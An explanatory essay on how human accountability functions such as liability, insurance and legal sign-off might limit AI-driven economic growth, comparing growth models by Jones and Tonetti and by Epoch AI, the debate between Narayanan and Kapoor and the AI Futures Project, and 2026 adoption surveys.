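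Spending patterns could help estimate the elasticity of substitution between human functions and automated work. In this example, human functions would grow from 10 percent of spending to about 99 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, but stay at 10 percent with an elasticity of 1. Researchers could therefore track whether audit fees, legal approval and insurance take up a growing share of costs as AI makes other work cheaper, though they would have to separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as stricter rules.

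### What economists assume about weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a similar formula for the US economy, with many tasks, all of them essential. Part of their evidence that the elasticity is below 1 is that the share of income going to the owners of computers fell from around 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3 percent, even as computing power grew rapidly. They use 0.3, partly because published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are also below 1. In the example above, an elasticity of 0.3 would limit the rise in output to 2.7-fold.

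They also work out what would happen if AI did some tasks with unlimited productivity and nothing else changed:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by only about 18 percent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

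Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the pace of American private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 and accelerates without limit around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

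In the slower simulation, the results look the same for 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks stay human forever or machines eventually do every task. On that path, a permanent need for human accountability would matter much less this century than how quickly other human work shrinks. In the faster simulation, whether growth explodes depends on whether that 3 percent is ever automated.

These results depend on a rough measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them over the decades. From this, they estimate that in private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half the ChatGPT estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. They mark the paper as preliminary.

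Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links limit growth, but *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) still puts growth at 30 percent or more by 2040, partly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier than Jones does.

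### Epoch AI's growth model

Epoch AI's growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), produces much faster growth. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, the extra output pays for more computing power, and the cycle repeats. The model's default elasticity is about 0.6, which Epoch AI chose from the middle of published estimates for the whole economy. That value would allow a 30-fold rise in the example with *H* and *A*, and would raise the gain in Jones and Tonetti's calculation about cognitive work from 18 percent to about 87 percent.

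Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that in the default version of a model they helped to build, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They consider the model's default result of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI warns that the results depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts.

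The model includes obstacles to growth. Building factories and data centres quickly costs more, and users can switch on three others: investors are uncertain how much work AI will be able to do, developers see a lower return from research, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

None of these obstacles stops anyone from using AI that already works. A single planner, who wants the best outcome for everybody, assigns tasks to AI whenever that is worthwhile, so the model leaves out patients who can sue and insurers who can refuse cover. When Potlogea and Ho write that AI has automated all tasks, they mean that it can do them. They acknowledge the criticism that the model does not represent how technologies spread through the economy. *GATE* mentions that later versions could include rules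 that protect occupations such as lawyers and judges.

Neither model represents liability or accountability explicitly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, so a legal requirement for a person's signature could appear only as a task at which machines are unproductive. The requirement would then look like an engineering problem that is gradually solved as machines improve. A real requirement may remain long after machines outperform people at the task, then end on the day a new law takes effect.

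A modeller could add the missing step by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks for which customers, courts and insurers accept it. If AI could do 60 percent of tasks but were accepted for half of them, only 30 percent would count, and growth in Epoch AI's default version would drop from about the explosive threshold to a little over 20 percent. The acceptance share would differ between occupations, depending partly on the cost of separating a task from the rest of a job, and nobody has the data to estimate it.

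### Whether institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think institutions largely determine how fast AI changes the economy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains their view that a technology passes through four stages: researchers invent it, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt to them. Progress at the early stages depends on lessons from the later ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

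Narayanan and Kapoor base this partly on about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also cite a tool that the health software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

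The sepsis tool was inaccurate, so it is an example of weak technology. They claim more generally that better AI would not remove the other barriers. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI with air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious costs of not replacing it. They expect slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view.

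The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Its post *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* counters that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract and staff training, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The post cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco area, thinks the figure for doctors is about right.

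The figure is good evidence that hospital procedures do not keep AI out of patient care. But a doctor who bypasses the committee that buys software and asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still makes the decision, signs the prescription, answers for the result and can be sued. A high rate of use by doctors is therefore compatible with a rule that keeps AI from replacing any of them.

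The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it does not require most employers to move quickly. The Project expects superintelligent AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. An AI might well draft better rules than officials do, but it could not so easily produce the record of safe use that insurers and regulators often want before they insure or approve a system.

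### A long timeline without institutions

Ege Erdil, who started the project that became Epoch AI's growth model, argued in 2025 for timelines about as long as Narayanan and Kapoor's, but for different reasons. His median estimate was that AI would be able to do all remote work in about 20 years, and he gave about a 30 percent chance of this happening within ten.

Erdil estimated that people around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year for such work. At its recent growth rate, the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, would reach that amount in seven or eight years. He expected growth to slow before then, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

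He also estimated that if chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would in 20 years buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, based on his rough estimate of a brain's computing power. He thought AI was unlikely to greatly accelerate its own development before then by improving software alone, because researchers also need real-world data and chips for experiments.

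Erdil's argument does not directly involve accountability. Accountability may have an indirect effect, since companies have less reason to pay for AI if they cannot use its work without a person's approval. But Nvidia's revenue depends on what its customers expect to earn from AI, so it can rise years before actual use does. The argument gives a reason to expect AI to take a long time to learn the work, but little support for the claim that institutions will delay AI that can already do it.

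### Adoption in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Newer surveys show how far use has spread, though each measures something different.

One in four US businesses uses AI, and more than 60 percent do in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These shares count a bakery with three employees the same as a bank, and they don't show whether a firm uses AI for a few emails or to process every invoice. The high share in computing and publishing fits the idea that AI spreads fastest where few rules require a person's signature, but language models are also unusually good at the work those firms do.

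In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent said they used it every day. The 53 percent is about twice the share of businesses that use AI. Large companies may account for much of the gap, because they employ many people and may be more likely to use AI. Some of it could also come from workers who use AI without telling their employer, as the AI Futures Project's argument would suggest. If daily users handed a quarter of their work to AI and nobody else used it, AI would be doing about 4 percent of employees' work. Gallup's figures do not show how much of that work people check.

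In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that benefits come only after companies reorganise. But profits can also stay level when AI works well. If every accounting firm in a city halved its costs, competition would probably make the firms pass most of the saving on to clients.

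These figures are hard to reconcile with either side's boldest claims, since institutions have not kept AI out of the workplace and AI is not yet doing most of the work there. The figures are much weaker evidence of which side is right about the next ten years. A few thousand researchers at AI companies would barely affect the results of a national survey, so adoption could look slow on average even if the AI Futures Project's scenario came true. Adoption could also become nearly universal without refuting Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to supervise AI as it takes over more tasks.

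A better test would count the decisions that AI makes without a person's approval, and record who pays when one goes wrong. The count would include Waymo's half a million rides a week and the eye scans that IDx-DR reads without a physician, but not the answers ChatGPT gives to the 76 percent of doctors who consult it.

### How leaving out these functions distorts forecasts

A forecast that omits these functions will usually put adoption too early, because it assumes that people start using AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. The delay was a few months for Doctronic's renewals and nearly three years for Aurora's warning lights, and Medicare's rule on scans has no end date. A three-year delay would be a large error in a forecast that AI will do most work by 2030, but a small one in a forecast for 2060.

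Slow adoption should delay AI capabilities much less than economic growth, since AI companies need nobody's approval to use their own models in research. It could still hold capabilities back. Customers' payments help fund the computing power for new models, so fewer paying customers would mean less computing power. Some skills may also improve only through real-world use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of driverless cars, which took more than two decades to develop because companies had to test each improvement cautiously on the road. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a future AI that learned as efficiently would need far less practice. If so, slow adoption would delay capabilities less.

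The delay could end suddenly. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, output rises about 10-fold when human functions have a weight of 0.1. If a change in the law or a new kind of insurance cut that weight to 0.01, output would be about 91 times its original level, without any improvement in AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues more generally that when tasks depend on one another, the last ones to be automated are worth much more than the earlier ones. Even a steady pace of automation can then make growth accelerate.

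The reward for removing a bottleneck also grows as AI improves. In that example, nearly all spending would go to functions people still perform, so an insurer that found a safe way to cover AI's mistakes could sell policies to almost every industry. Pressure to change the rules would be strongest when the rest of the work had become very cheap.

Competition could have the same effect. Second Thoughts suggests that start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might overtake more careful rivals. This is most likely with products that cross borders easily. A country that let AI design and approve furniture could sell it abroad at lower prices, but a pharmacy in Ohio cannot fill a prescription that state law doesn't recognise.

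A rival that does without a function also finds out whether customers wanted it. If they valued having someone to answer for mistakes, they may leave after the first serious failure. If the function was there only because a rule required it, the rival can keep growing until a regulator steps in, as California did with Cruise, or until the rule changes. Forecasters who assume the slow adoption of the mid-2020s will continue could therefore be as wrong as those who ignore the delays.

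Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring some risks forward, because damage to one link can cause large losses. A criminal who uses AI to break into the financial system, for example, does not need a licence, an insurer or customers' trust, so these requirements may not delay the harm.
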